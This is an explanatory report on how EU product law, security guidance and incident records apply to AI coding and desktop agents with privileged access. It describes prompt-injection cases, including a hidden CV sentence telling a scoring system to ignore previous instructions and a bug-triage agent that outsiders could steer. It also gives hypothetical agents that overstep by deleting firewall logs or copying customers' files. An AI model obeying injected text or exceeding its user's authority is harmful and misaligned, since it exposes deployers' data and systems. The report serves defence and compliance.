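# How laws, security standards and purchasing rules cover AI coding and desktop agents with privileged access

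## Coding and desktop agents: what they can do and who is responsible

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. A coding agent reads and edits source code, runs commands and installs software packages, in a programmer's editor, in a terminal window or on a remote server; Claude Code, Codex and Devin are examples. A desktop agent operates a person's computer more generally, opening files and using applications on their behalf. Both kinds usually have privileged access, meaning permissions that let them change a system, read passwords and keys, or act under someone's account. No single law covers such agents. Product law, AI law, organisations' security duties and government purchasing conditions each apply to some agents in some uses. Which rules apply depends largely on what the agent does, whose permissions it uses and for whom it acts.

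*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand et al., 2026), a survey of 142 studies, sorts programming tools into six levels, from L0, where a tool suggests the next few words of code, to L5, where an agent starts maintenance work on its own. The steps to L3 and L4 matter most for security. At L3 the agent begins to run commands, so a mistake can damage the programmer's machine or a build server. At L4 the programmer stops approving each action and reviews only the finished result, by which time a flaw may already have reached shared systems. The level depends on how the agent is used, so the same agent is at L2 while its user approves every change and at L4 when it runs unattended in the cloud. Classifying an agent by its name and version alone will therefore sometimes give the wrong level.

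### One bug fix, step by step

For example, a programmer at a payroll software company might find that overtime is wrong for shifts that cross midnight. She asks the coding agent on her laptop to fix the bug, add a date-handling package, run the tests and open a change request (usually called a "pull request"), which colleagues review before the new code joins the shared copy.

*Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, by the OpenAI engineer Wiesen, describes how Codex combines a model that runs in the cloud with a program on the laptop, called the harness. The harness manages the conversation and runs the commands that the model's output calls for. The model does not act on the laptop directly, so every permission discussed below belongs to the harness, which gets it from the programmer.

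The agent starts by reading her request, the source files, the bug report and any instruction files, which are project files that an agent treats as directions. It uses her permission to read files, and the limits on that access can be loose. According to GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools*, the built-in file tools of GitLab's agents stay inside the project, but the shell commands they run can reach every file, including those outside it.

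Then it edits the overtime calculation, which takes permission to write. In its most cautious mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools access anything outside the folder where the user started it. Anthropic notes that this boundary is only a prompt, so a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere her account can. OpenAI's documentation for Codex also distinguishes between what the agent can technically do and when it must stop and ask.

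Adding the date package requires access to the network and a package registry, a public library of reusable code. The package may pull in others, and many installers run a script from the package as soon as it is downloaded, under the programmer's account, so strangers' code can run on her laptop before anyone has looked at it. The model may also choose a bad package. Jha and colleagues cite evidence that models recommend packages that do not exist, so an attacker can register the name. Codex has no internet access by default and needs the user's approval for this step, while GitLab's local agents can make network requests from the workstation.

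When the agent runs the tests, it starts new processes that receive the session's environment variables, which are named values where programmers often keep keys. GitLab withholds three of its own tokens from its agents and passes on the rest. Whatever the tests print goes back to the model, which usually runs in a provider's data centre rather than on the laptop.

To open the change request, the agent needs the stored token that identifies the programmer to the code-hosting service, which may well record her as the author. The request then starts the build pipeline, the automated service that tests, packages and publishes the software. Pipelines have their own credentials, sometimes more powerful than any employee's, such as the right to publish a release. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats them as a way for an agent to gain privileges. Running the same job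 in the vendor's cloud considerably narrows the access that the programmer's token gives the agent. In sessions that Anthropic hosts, the machine where the agent works never receives the programmer's GitHub credential, only a short-lived substitute.

### Why the agent has the programmer's access

Operating systems grant permissions to accounts, so a program that a programmer starts runs with her account's permissions. Wiesen writes that by default Codex "can do everything the user can do". Security researchers use the term "ambient authority" for credentials and permissions that are available to any program running in an environment.

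A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, also runs under her account, but it opens the files she names and those they refer to, applies a fixed procedure, and does much the same thing each time. With an agent, according to *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), the harness has the user's privileges while the model chooses the resources on which those privileges act. That choice depends on everything the model has read so far. Identical prompts may also lead to different actions, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. So nobody can tell from the request alone which resources the agent will use. Wiesen ran into this problem on Windows, which has a strong isolation feature for applications whose needs are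 known in advance. Codex's needs are not, since a job may call for Git, Python, a package manager or any other program on the machine.

Older developer tools already carried some of the same risks. Editors load extensions that update themselves, and package managers ran strangers' code long before agents existed. In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan start from the fact that developers' machines were already a weak point, because developers work with elevated privileges and feed their work directly into production systems. An agent adds a component that turns text into commands. It also tends to keep its permissions for too long. *Lingering Authority* (2026) singles out this problem, in which access that made sense for one part of a task stays open after that part is over. In the payroll job, the network access needed for the date package may still be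 open an hour later, when the agent is reading something else.

A desktop agent also inherits its user's permissions, but it can reach more systems, since the user's account may give access to mail, calendars, shared drives and business applications. The five-country guidance gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and has broad permission to write to company machines. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. It deletes the logs because its own permissions allow that, regardless of the requester's. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer permissions gets to use its permissions on their behalf. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken strictly, that would rule out much of what programmers now do with them, including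 work on payroll code.

### Prompt injection

Someone without an account can steer an agent through prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it to make the agent follow an outsider's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's AI system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the system may do it.

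The title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent that by sending commands and data separately, so that the database does not run data as commands. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can label parts of the text or train the model to give some parts more weight, but neither method creates a firm boundary. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that designers should instead limit the damage, assuming that an attacker can use any tool the model can.

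This is especially hard to handle in code because software documentation is full of legitimate instructions ("install this first"), so, as Jha and colleagues observe, a filter has to judge which instructions belong there. In the payroll job, the outsider's text could be in the bug report, a code comment or the date package's documentation. Text of this kind has already led to commands running on developers' machines. David C relays a simple rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, the payroll agent would lose its access as soon as it opened the new package's documentation, before it had run any tests.

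### What component lists and build records can show

The payroll software goes on to customers, who cannot see the laptop. Two kinds of record are supposed to help them.

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies set out what each entry should hold in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), including the component's name, version, producer and licence, and a hash (a fingerprint computed from the file). The list should also cover the components of those components. If someone later finds a flaw in a component, customers can search the list to see whether their software contains it. That works only if the list is complete, and Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026), in *Poking Around in the Dark*, question whether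 people agree on which components belong in one.

An SBOM for the payroll software would list the date package but not the agent that chose it. The minimum fields include one for a tool's name, but it refers to the tool that generated the SBOM.

A provenance record covers the build. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* describes signed records that tie a package to its repository, the exact version of the source and the event that triggered the build. GitHub warns that these records do not guarantee security and bring no benefit until somebody verifies them. SLSA, an industry specification for these records and for the build services that produce them, aims to stop tampering between source and package. It does not cover whether the programmers wrote safe code, whether the producer is honest, or how well the dependencies were protected. Suppose that injected text led the payroll agent to write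 a harmful line, and that a hurried colleague approved it. The provenance record would still be accurate, because it would show the right repository, pipeline and version. Attackers can also compromise the build itself. SLSA (2026) reported that attackers who got inside a genuine release process published 84 malicious packages with valid provenance.

### Five parties

The rules assign duties to five parties. The model provider trains and runs the model. The agent vendor supplies the agent, including its harness. The deployer is the organisation that installs the agent and lets its staff use it. The software producer makes the software that the agent helps to write. The customer is whoever receives that software, such as a hospital that uses it to pay its nurses.

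One organisation can have several of these roles. Anthropic and OpenAI are each both a model provider and an agent vendor, and the payroll company is both a deployer and a software producer. A hospital whose finance office installs a desktop agent is a deployer even though it produces no software. When a vendor builds on another company's model, the model provider is responsible for the model's vulnerability to injected text, and the vendor for the harness's failure to enforce a permission.

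Changing a setting can also shift responsibility. Anthropic isolates the cloud sessions it hosts, but if an organisation routes those sessions to its own servers, it becomes responsible for isolation, network limits and Git credentials. Responsibility for checking MCP servers also falls on the deployer. These are programs that offer an agent extra tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard since late 2024. Anthropic reviews connectors before listing them in its directory but says it does not audit the security of any MCP server, so a deployer that allows one must check its security itself or go without a check.

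Official documents use other names for these parties, and the names overlap in confusing ways. The five-country guidance addresses "developers", meaning people who build agents, not programmers who use them. CISA's term "producer" covers every "manufacturer" under EU law, as well as some parties that are not manufacturers.

### Product, tool and actor

The same agent can be three things in law, often on the same afternoon.

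A coding or desktop agent is a product that a vendor sells or gives away. Product law covers how the vendor designed it, whether it has known flaws and how long the vendor will keep fixing them. The main example is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. According to BSI, Germany's federal cyber security office, the Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, makes manufacturers draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM), and applies in full from 11 December 2027.

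Inside the payroll company, the agent is a tool in a development process. Here the rules apply mostly to the software producer and place few requirements on the agent itself. They cover whether the company reviewed the change, checked the date package and can document its build. Government purchasing conditions work this way. If the company sells in the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act applies a second time in the same way, because the payroll software is a product too and the payroll company is its manufacturer.

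The agent also acts with someone's credentials, so laws on organisational security, personal data and incident reporting apply. These laws fall on the deployer, whose systems and records the agent can reach. It is hard to tell afterwards whether the agent or the employee took an action. When an agent works under a person's account, or under a trusted identity of its own that someone has hijacked, its actions look legitimate in the logs. The five-country guidance therefore calls for each agent to have a distinct identity with its own keys. OpenAI (2026), in an account of how it runs Codex internally, adds that security teams need to govern what agents can access, when a human must approve, and what records explain their behaviour.

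Who is responsible depends on which description fits. Suppose a sentence hidden in the date package's documentation leads the agent to copy a key from the laptop and add a flaw to the overtime code. If the harness let through a command that its own settings forbade, the vendor is answerable for a defective product. The payroll company is responsible as producer for the flaw in the software it shipped, whatever tool wrote it. It is also responsible as deployer for the stolen key, with separate reporting deadlines if the key gave access to anyone's salary records. The hospital may have no contract with the agent vendor and may never learn that an agent was involved.

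## Listing what an agent can reach and how it has failed

The payroll company cannot work out which rules apply to its agents until it knows which agents it has and what each one can access. Vendors' documentation covers part of this, but the rest depends on the stored keys, add-ons and open projects on each machine, so somebody has to list them. Reports of past incidents help because they show which items on the list attackers wanted.

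### Making the inventory

The consultancy Thoughtworks advises development teams to ask, before they adopt a tool, why they need it, where it comes from, what access it requires and how they will maintain it. Teams should then work out what a compromised copy of the tool could do, such as changing code on the programmer's machine, pushing changes to the shared copy of the code, altering a deployment pipeline or reaching customer data. These questions, together with the places vendors tell victims to check after an incident, lead to seven kinds of entry in the list.

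| Entry | What to write down | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in use | Version, user, account it runs under, whether it asks before acting | Programs and packages on each machine, compared with the approved list |
| Extensions | Publisher, marketplace, whether it updates itself | The editor's list of add-ons, on each machine |
| MCP servers | Who runs it, what tools it offers, what it can sign in to | Agent settings, both the user's and each project's |
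| Instruction and configuration files | What they can set off, who may change them | Every project folder, including hidden files |
| Credentials within reach | What each one unlocks and when it expires | Environment variables, key files, cloud logins, command history |
| Update channels | Source, and whether the version is fixed or always the newest | Dependency files, internal mirrors, caches, container images |
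| Paths into the build pipeline | Which agents run there, who can trigger them, what credentials the jobs hold | Pipeline definitions and service accounts |

Companies easily undercount their agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, research that Laura Tacho published in February 2026 put monthly use of AI coding assistants at 92.6% of developers and weekly use at about three quarters. A software company whose list shows agents on a third of its programmers' laptops has probably missed some. Thoughtworks gives development teams the main responsibility for their own tools. That works for the payroll company but not for the hospital finance office with a desktop agent, where the IT department will have to take responsibility.

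The entry for the programmer's code-hosting token should also mention what the build pipeline's credentials can do, because a change request starts the pipeline.

Such a list is best started before an incident, because a company that has kept dated records of versions can check in minutes whether it ever installed a bad release. Without those records, it must search old build logs and caches.

### Three kinds of failure

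An attacker can replace the tool, so users install something the vendor never meant to release. An outsider can manipulate a genuine tool through the text or files it reads. The agent can also do more than its user asked, with no attacker involved.

Many rules depend on an attack or a flaw, so they treat these failures differently. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to an opinion piece in Eurasia Review. That duty covers a replaced tool fairly easily. When text misleads an agent, the vendor can argue that the product worked as designed and that the user chose to open the file. When an agent oversteps, nobody has exploited anything, so only the duty to report severe incidents could apply.

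### When an attacker replaces the tool

Extensions often update themselves, so every customer's security depends partly on the vendor's release process. In July 2025 an attacker used an access token with too wide a scope to put malicious code into the public source of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for the Visual Studio Code editor. The release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the code reached customers but failed to run because of a syntax error. AWS withdrew the version but did not say how many people had installed it or how long it was available. AWS also changed its account within two days. The first text of the bulletin, which TheNote (2025) copied, described an "attempted" modification and reported no effect on end users,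 so a customer who read only that text had little reason to remove anything.

Marketplaces can also spread bad versions. Malicious copies of the Claude Code extension were available in the Cursor editor's marketplace for about 11 hours in October 2026.

Installed agents belong on the list even if nobody is using them. On 26 August 2025 attackers exploited a flaw in the automation of Nx, a build tool with about six million weekly installs. They stole its publishing token and released malicious versions on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The malicious code searched each machine for sensitive data, tried to use AI tools already installed there, such as Claude and Gemini, and posted what it found in public GitHub repositories. The exposure lasted four hours according to Nx's own account (Strumpflohner, *S1ngularity*) and just over five according to the security company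 StepSecurity (Kurmi, 2025, *s1ngularity*). BeyondMachines reports that researchers at the security company Wiz documented more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files.

Nx noticed the bad packages because they lacked provenance records, but npm does not block packages without such records, so customers could still install them. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that Nx's editor extension had installed the malicious versions automatically, so an inventory of only the packages that programmers chose to install would have missed them. It also reports that two days after the first attack, when the packages had long since been removed, the attackers used stolen tokens to make some victims' private repositories public.

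Attackers have also entered build pipelines through a security tool. Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security, checks software for security problems and usually runs in the pipeline, near its credentials. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February 2026, when attackers took a privileged token from the project's automation. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining credentials to publish a malicious release and to redirect existing version labels to their own code. Pipelines that followed those labels ran the malicious code before the ordinary scan, so the job appeared to succeed. The exposure lasted from just over three hours to about twelve, depending on the component. The attackers got back in on 22 March. The security vendor Minimus, in *Trivy v0.69.4 Software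 Supply Chain Attack*, gives an estimate of at least 1,000 affected business environments, but Aqua has published no count.

Aqua's list of what the malicious code looked for is a good checklist for the credentials row. It covers more than 50 file locations, including cloud logins, database passwords, package-registry tokens, encryption keys, VPN settings and command history. An agent that runs under the programmer's account can usually read most of them too.

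One of the stolen credentials gave access to LiteLLM, a gateway that connects programs to many AI models. On 24 March attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. LiteLLM believes the attack came through Trivy, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms the link. PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), but an alert from the National Health Service in England implies about three hours. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Hnyk also found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases.

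Some people installed LiteLLM without choosing to, because it can come as a dependency of an agent framework or an MCP server. The entry for each MCP server should therefore also list the packages it needs. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks to one campaign by a group called TeamPCP. Aqua, which found that name in the malware, says it could be a false flag, but the overlap with the group's earlier tools makes the attribution plausible.

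The most recent case of a replaced package involved Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. It is not a coding agent, but programmers install it on the same laptops and in the same pipelines. On 17 November 2026 somebody uploaded two unauthorised versions to PyPI, both of which stole credentials. Taylor (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, explains that the malicious code was in the published packages and not in the source repository, so customers could not have found it by reviewing the source. The code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the package. According to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, one version was available for 31 minutes and the other for about eight, with an estimated 150 downloads. Taylor's statement of 25 November gave neither a cause nor a number of victims.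 Microsoft reopened the repository on 30 November.

The stolen data could have included more than stored keys. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the code also requested new access tokens from cloud services, though StepSecurity found no confirmation that any service issued one. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told the site that a build system able to request such tokens "is itself a credential". The inventory should therefore record the credentials a machine is allowed to request as well as those it stores.

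### When an outsider misleads the tool

From 21 December 2025, the build system for Cline, a coding agent, used a second AI agent to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands while reading it. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, describes this as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", the ability to run commands. The agent had few permissions, but it shared storage with the job that published Cline's releases, which gave an attacker a route to the publishing credentials.

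The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline that installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on the user's machine. That version was available for about eight hours, and StepSecurity estimated that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times.

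Cline rates the harm as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate project and nobody's data leaked. That is a fair assessment of the outcome, but thousands of machines may have gained an agent that nobody had approved, and an inventory made the week before would not show it. The case also fits two kinds of failure, because one agent's vulnerability to misleading text let an attacker replace another agent.

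Files in a project can have a similar effect without any model reading them. On 5 June 2026, according to StepSecurity, an attacker used a contributor's account to add configuration files to a Microsoft project. Opening the project in an AI coding tool or editor then ran code on the programmer's machine. Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in an automated sweep that took 105 seconds. The Hacker News (2026) describes all 73 as compromised, while StepSecurity describes a malicious change to one. Microsoft said it had notified "a small number of customers" who might have downloaded affected content, but gave no figure.

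AWS also fixed a related flaw in software behind Amazon Q Developer. Opening a malicious project could run commands from its configuration files. SC Media reported that this could happen without the user's consent, but AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) states that the user must first choose to trust the project when asked. Programmers click through that prompt many times a week, so the difference may matter more legally than for security. AWS learned of the flaw on 20 April, fixed it on 12 May and published its bulletin on 23 June.

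AWS's bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) also acknowledges prompt injection in the strict sense. A researcher found that text hidden in a file could steer two of the company's coding tools, partly because some routine commands ran without asking the user. Infosecurity Magazine describes a critical flaw in the open-source agent OpenCode that could have let a hostile remote MCP server run code on a programmer's machine while the agent was signing in. Both findings concern what could happen, so they are weaker evidence of actual harm than the Nx or Cline cases, but they still justify recording who operates each server.

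### When the agent oversteps

All the incidents above involved an attacker or a researcher looking for a way in. An agent can also cause damage during an ordinary task. The five-country guidance gives a hypothetical example of an update agent that deletes firewall logs. Eurasia Review describes another, in which a vendor's agent repairing a backup program adds a diagnostic feature that copies customers' files to a place they never chose. The second scenario would also require a faulty release process.

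A hypothetical example cannot show how common the problem is, but it shows which entries in the list matter. Replacing stolen keys does not help when an agent used its own permissions, and there is no malicious version to remove. The damage depends on the access the agent had at the time and on whether anyone can later tell its actions from the employee's.

### What the case reports leave out

None of these reports gives the chance that a particular user will suffer such an incident in a year. Calculating that would require counts of victims and users over the same period. Download counts can't substitute for victim counts, because a build service may download the same package dozens of times a day, while an internal mirror may download it once and pass it to a whole company. They also don't show whether the code found anything worth stealing. The security company OX reported 192,534 monthly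 downloads of the Agent Framework, but that figure covers the whole project, not just the two bad versions, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*. The estimate of 150 is far smaller and is an extrapolation.

The public cases are also a skewed sample. Registries and security companies watch popular open-source packages closely and can compare a published package with its source. Outsiders can't check a company's private MCP server this way, or see when its desktop agent did more than it should have. An agent with no published incidents may be well protected, or it may just have few users and nobody checking it.

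## Deciding whether an agent is a regulated product under EU law

Once it has listed its agents, the payroll company can start with product law. The main law is the EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation 2024/2847, which covers hardware and software supplied in the EU, wherever the maker is based. Its reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, and almost all its other duties start on 11 December 2027. National authorities enforce it, and a manufacturer that breaches the Act's main duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Article 64).

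The Cyber Resilience Act was not written with agents in mind. Its few provisions on AI deal with the overlap with the EU's AI Act, so whether an agent is covered depends on general definitions. The European Commission published guidance on those definitions on 27 July 2026. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), an article by the security consultancy Schutzwerk, says the guidance runs to 84 pages, with 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts. The guidance is not binding. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from cyberresilienceact.eu, explains that only the Court of Justice can interpret EU law authoritatively, though national authorities will use the guidance as their reference point. The answers that follow are therefore interpretations, and an authority could disagree with several of them.

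### Is it a product, and does someone supply it commercially?

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which Article 3 defines as software or hardware together with its remote data processing. The product's intended or foreseeable use must include a connection to a device or network (Article 2), which every agent has. It is harder to tell whether a vendor supplies software or only access to a service. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance requires that the user obtain the software and run it on their own side. A phone app therefore counts, but a web application that people reach only through a browser does not, unless it supports a function of a product. Browser extensions also count, and by the same reasoning so do editor extensions that contain an agent and MCP servers that a programmer downloads. An MCP server that someone else runs and the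 agent only contacts is not a product on its own.

The supply must also be part of a commercial activity, a condition that free products can meet (Article 3(22)). Recital 15 lists other signs of commercial activity, such as using the software to sell other services, or requiring personal data for purposes beyond security and compatibility. Many agents are free to download but need a paid account with the same vendor, which fits the first of those signs. Article 4(3) allows vendors to release unfinished software that does not comply, such as a beta, but only for as long as testing requires and with a visible notice.

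The manufacturer is whoever markets the product under its own name, even if it bought most of the parts from others. A payroll company that adapts an agent for its own staff does not put it on the market, so it does not become the agent's manufacturer. The Act does not cover a package registry or marketplace that only hosts software (recital 20). An operator that supplies the software commercially is a distributor and must check that the product carries the CE mark, the manufacturer's sign that it meets EU requirements. A company that runs an extension marketplace as part of a paid editor could be either a host or a distributor.

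### Does the cloud model belong to the product?

The next test determines whether the vendor's duties cover only the program on the laptop or also the model in the data centre. Remote data processing counts as part of the product under three conditions, all of which must hold according to Schutzwerk. The processing must take place at a distance, the product must be unable to perform one of its functions without it, and the software must have been developed by the manufacturer or under its responsibility.

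A vendor that runs its own model meets all three conditions, because its agent can do nothing useful without the model. The security requirements then also cover the model service, but not the vendor's whole corporate network (recital 11).

A vendor that builds on another company's model usually doesn't meet the last condition. Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act*, which follows an earlier draft of the guidance, limits that condition to services built solely for the manufacturer and to its specifications. General-purpose online services normally fall outside it. According to Schutzwerk's account of the final text, an outside service is still a dependency that the manufacturer must assess like any other component. A model can therefore be part of the regulated product when its maker sells the agent, but an outside component when another company sells an agent built on it. It is less clear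 how the condition applies to a model that a provider trains specially for one agent vendor.

The systems that publish an agent's updates raise a similar problem, which matters because attackers used release systems against both Amazon Q Developer and Cline. The law firm Orrick reports in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that the guidance treats build pipelines and the infrastructure for distributing security updates as internal systems, outside the product. Schutzwerk reads the same guidance as covering an update service that the manufacturer operates. The disagreement has limited practical effect because Annex I separately requires manufacturers to distribute updates securely, whether or not their servers count as part of the product.

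### Which class does it fall in?

Most products belong to a default class, whose manufacturers may assess their own products without an outside check. The manufacturer tests the product, writes the technical documentation, declares on its own responsibility that the product complies, and adds the CE mark (Article 32 and Annex VIII).

Annex III lists "important" products, which face stricter assessment. Class I includes browsers, operating systems, password managers, software that removes malware and "privileged access management software". The last of these is for tools that control who gets privileged access, and the law firm HSF Kramer notes that the Commission's technical descriptions place those tools under identity management. An agent does not belong in this category merely because it has privileged access.

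Classification depends on a product's core functionality, which Orrick describes as the main features it needs to fulfil its intended purpose. An agent may therefore contain a listed component without being a listed product itself (Article 7(1)). For example, Class II includes software that runs isolated virtual systems. An agent that includes such software stays in the default class, but the same software sold separately may be a Class II product. A desktop agent whose main function is web browsing would fall in Class I.

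Manufacturers may assess their own Class I products only if they fully apply recognised standards or certification schemes. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the EU had not formally cited any such standard for the Act by 27 July 2026. Until it does, a Class I agent will generally need an assessment by an independent body. Class II products need one unless a certification scheme covers them.

Coding agents fall in the default class because they are not on the list of important products. This is odd for an agent that can publish software to thousands of customers, since it arguably meets one criterion for important products, the ability to disrupt or damage a large number of other products. The Commission can add coding agents to the list, normally with at least 12 months' notice. Until it does, the CE mark on most agents will be the vendor's own statement that the product complies.

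### Three agents

The hospital's finance office buys a subscription to a desktop agent that works in spreadsheets and email, and installs it on its computers. The agent is a commercially supplied product, and the default class applies. The vendor runs its own model, so the model service is part of the product.

The answer also depends on the release date. According to Orrick, a version enters the market when the vendor first offers it, and later downloads of the same version do not change that date. The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) gives the example of software that a company first offers on 1 January 2028 and updates slightly two weeks later. A copy of the updated software bought on 30 January still counts as placed on the market on 1 January. If the hospital's vendor releases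 its agent in November 2027, the main requirements may not apply to copies that the hospital installs in 2028. They would apply after a "substantial modification" (Article 69), but only to the modified part, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group. The reporting duty covers older versions even without such a modification.

A substantial modification is a change that affects compliance with the product's security requirements or alters its intended purpose. Schutzwerk stresses that this depends on the change's effect rather than the amount of code, so a small feature such as a persistent login can count if it exposes new tokens. Letting an agent run unattended or control a browser would probably qualify. Replacing the model without changing the program is harder to judge. A new model could make the agent easier to mislead, and under the guidance an update can qualify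 if it adds risks that the original assessment did not foresee. A vendor that planned for model changes and tests every new model has a good argument that it need not repeat the assessment.

A command-line agent counts as open source only if its source code is publicly available and its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. A repository that only paying customers can see does not qualify. Whether an open-source agent is regulated then depends on who publishes it and how they make money.

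A programmer who publishes an agent alone, free of charge, and lets users connect any model is outside the Act. A company that publishes an agent free of charge but designs it to sell access to its own models is probably a manufacturer, because it uses the software to earn money from another service. According to Orrick's account of the guidance, offering optional paid support or training does not by itself make a publisher a manufacturer.

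A foundation or company that supports open-source software over the long term, without being its manufacturer, is a "steward" and has lighter duties. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents (Article 24). It cannot use the CE mark, and authorities cannot fine it. A company that sells one edition of an agent and gives away another is the manufacturer of the first and a steward for the second. The Cybersecurity Coalition complains that the Commission did not exempt organisations that give only incidental support. People who contribute code but do not control releases have no duties.

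**An agent that runs only in the cloud.** If the payroll company's programmers use an agent only through a web browser, and it works on a copy of the code on the vendor's servers, they install nothing and the agent is not a product. NIS2, an EU directive on network security, may cover the vendor as a cloud provider.

If the vendor adds an editor extension that starts cloud sessions, the extension is a product. The vendor's cloud service probably becomes part of that product, because the extension cannot start sessions without it. Schutzwerk notes that the test covers any function, not just the main one. The vendor would then have duties under both laws, an overlap that the Cybersecurity Coalition says the guidance leaves unresolved. If the vendor instead supplies software that lets customers run the sessions on their own servers, that software is also a product.

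### What the Act requires of an agent with privileged access

The manufacturer must first assess the product's security risks, considering its intended purpose, foreseeable use and operating environment, and the assets it needs to protect (Article 13). This assessment determines how far the requirements in Annex I apply. Those requirements matter most for privileged access.

| Place in Annex I | Requirement | What it could mean for an agent |
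|---|---|---|
| Part I, 2(a) | No known exploitable vulnerabilities on release | No unfixed flaw that lets a project file run commands |
| Part I, 2(b) | Secure default settings | Isolation and approval prompts switched on from the start |
| Part I, 2(d) | Protection from unauthorised access | Checks on which servers and users can direct the agent |
| Part I, 2(e) and 2(g) | Confidentiality, and no more data than necessary | Limits on the keys, files and test output that reach the model |
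| Part I, 2(f) | Protection of commands, programs and settings from changes the user did not authorise | Protection of instruction files, settings and commands from outsiders |
| Part I, 2(j) and 2(k) | Few points of attack, and limits on the damage from an incident | Isolation from the rest of the machine, narrow network access |
| Part I, 2(l) | Records of relevant internal activity, which users can switch off | A log of commands and file access |
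| Part II, 7 | Secure distribution of updates | Protected publishing credentials |

None of these requirements mentions least privilege (giving a program only the access it needs) or human approval. A vendor could derive both from points 2(b) and 2(k), but only if its own risk assessment showed they were needed.

Prompt injection is the hardest case. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and prompt injection fits that definition. Recital 51, on high-risk AI systems, also lists attempts by outsiders to alter a system's behaviour among the risks to assess. Developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, as David C warned, but the Act probably does not keep every agent off the market for that reason. A literal reading of point 2(a) would do so, but the point applies on the basis of the risk assessment. According to Orrick, the guidance allows a manufacturer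 to release a product with some remaining risk if it has addressed that risk sufficiently. If no available measure is enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

That makes the vendor's limits on damage central to compliance. A warning to users will not be enough. Schutzwerk gives the example of a product whose instructions say to use it only on trusted networks, and concludes that the note does not replace authentication. By the same reasoning, a note telling programmers to open only trusted projects would not replace isolation, because the maker of a coding agent knows that programmers open strangers' code as part of their job.

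Point 2(c) requires automatic security updates by default where appropriate, but automatic updates also delivered the malicious Nx versions to programmers who had not chosen them. Recital 56 relaxes the requirement for products in professional networks, so a vendor can reasonably let companies hold an update back while they check it. Annex I also requires vendors to separate security updates from new features where technically feasible, which would help a company that wants a fix for its agent without the new abilities.

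Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the expected period of use if that is shorter. They must also provide instructions that state when support ends and describe foreseeable situations in which the product could create significant risks (Annex II). Deployers can read these instructions, but the technical documentation, which contains the full risk assessment and test reports, goes to authorities on request.

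### The company that builds software with an agent

From December 2027, the payroll company, as the manufacturer of its own software, will have the same duties for that software as the agent vendor has for the agent. Some of these duties affect how the company's programmers use agents.

Article 13 requires a manufacturer to take its risk assessment into account during planning, design, development, production, delivery and maintenance. An agent that changes the overtime calculation is part of development, and one in the build pipeline is part of production. The assessment should therefore cover what happens if injected text reaches either agent, even though the Act has no separate rules for programming tools. The manufacturer must also take account of changes in its development process, and introducing coding agents is a large change.

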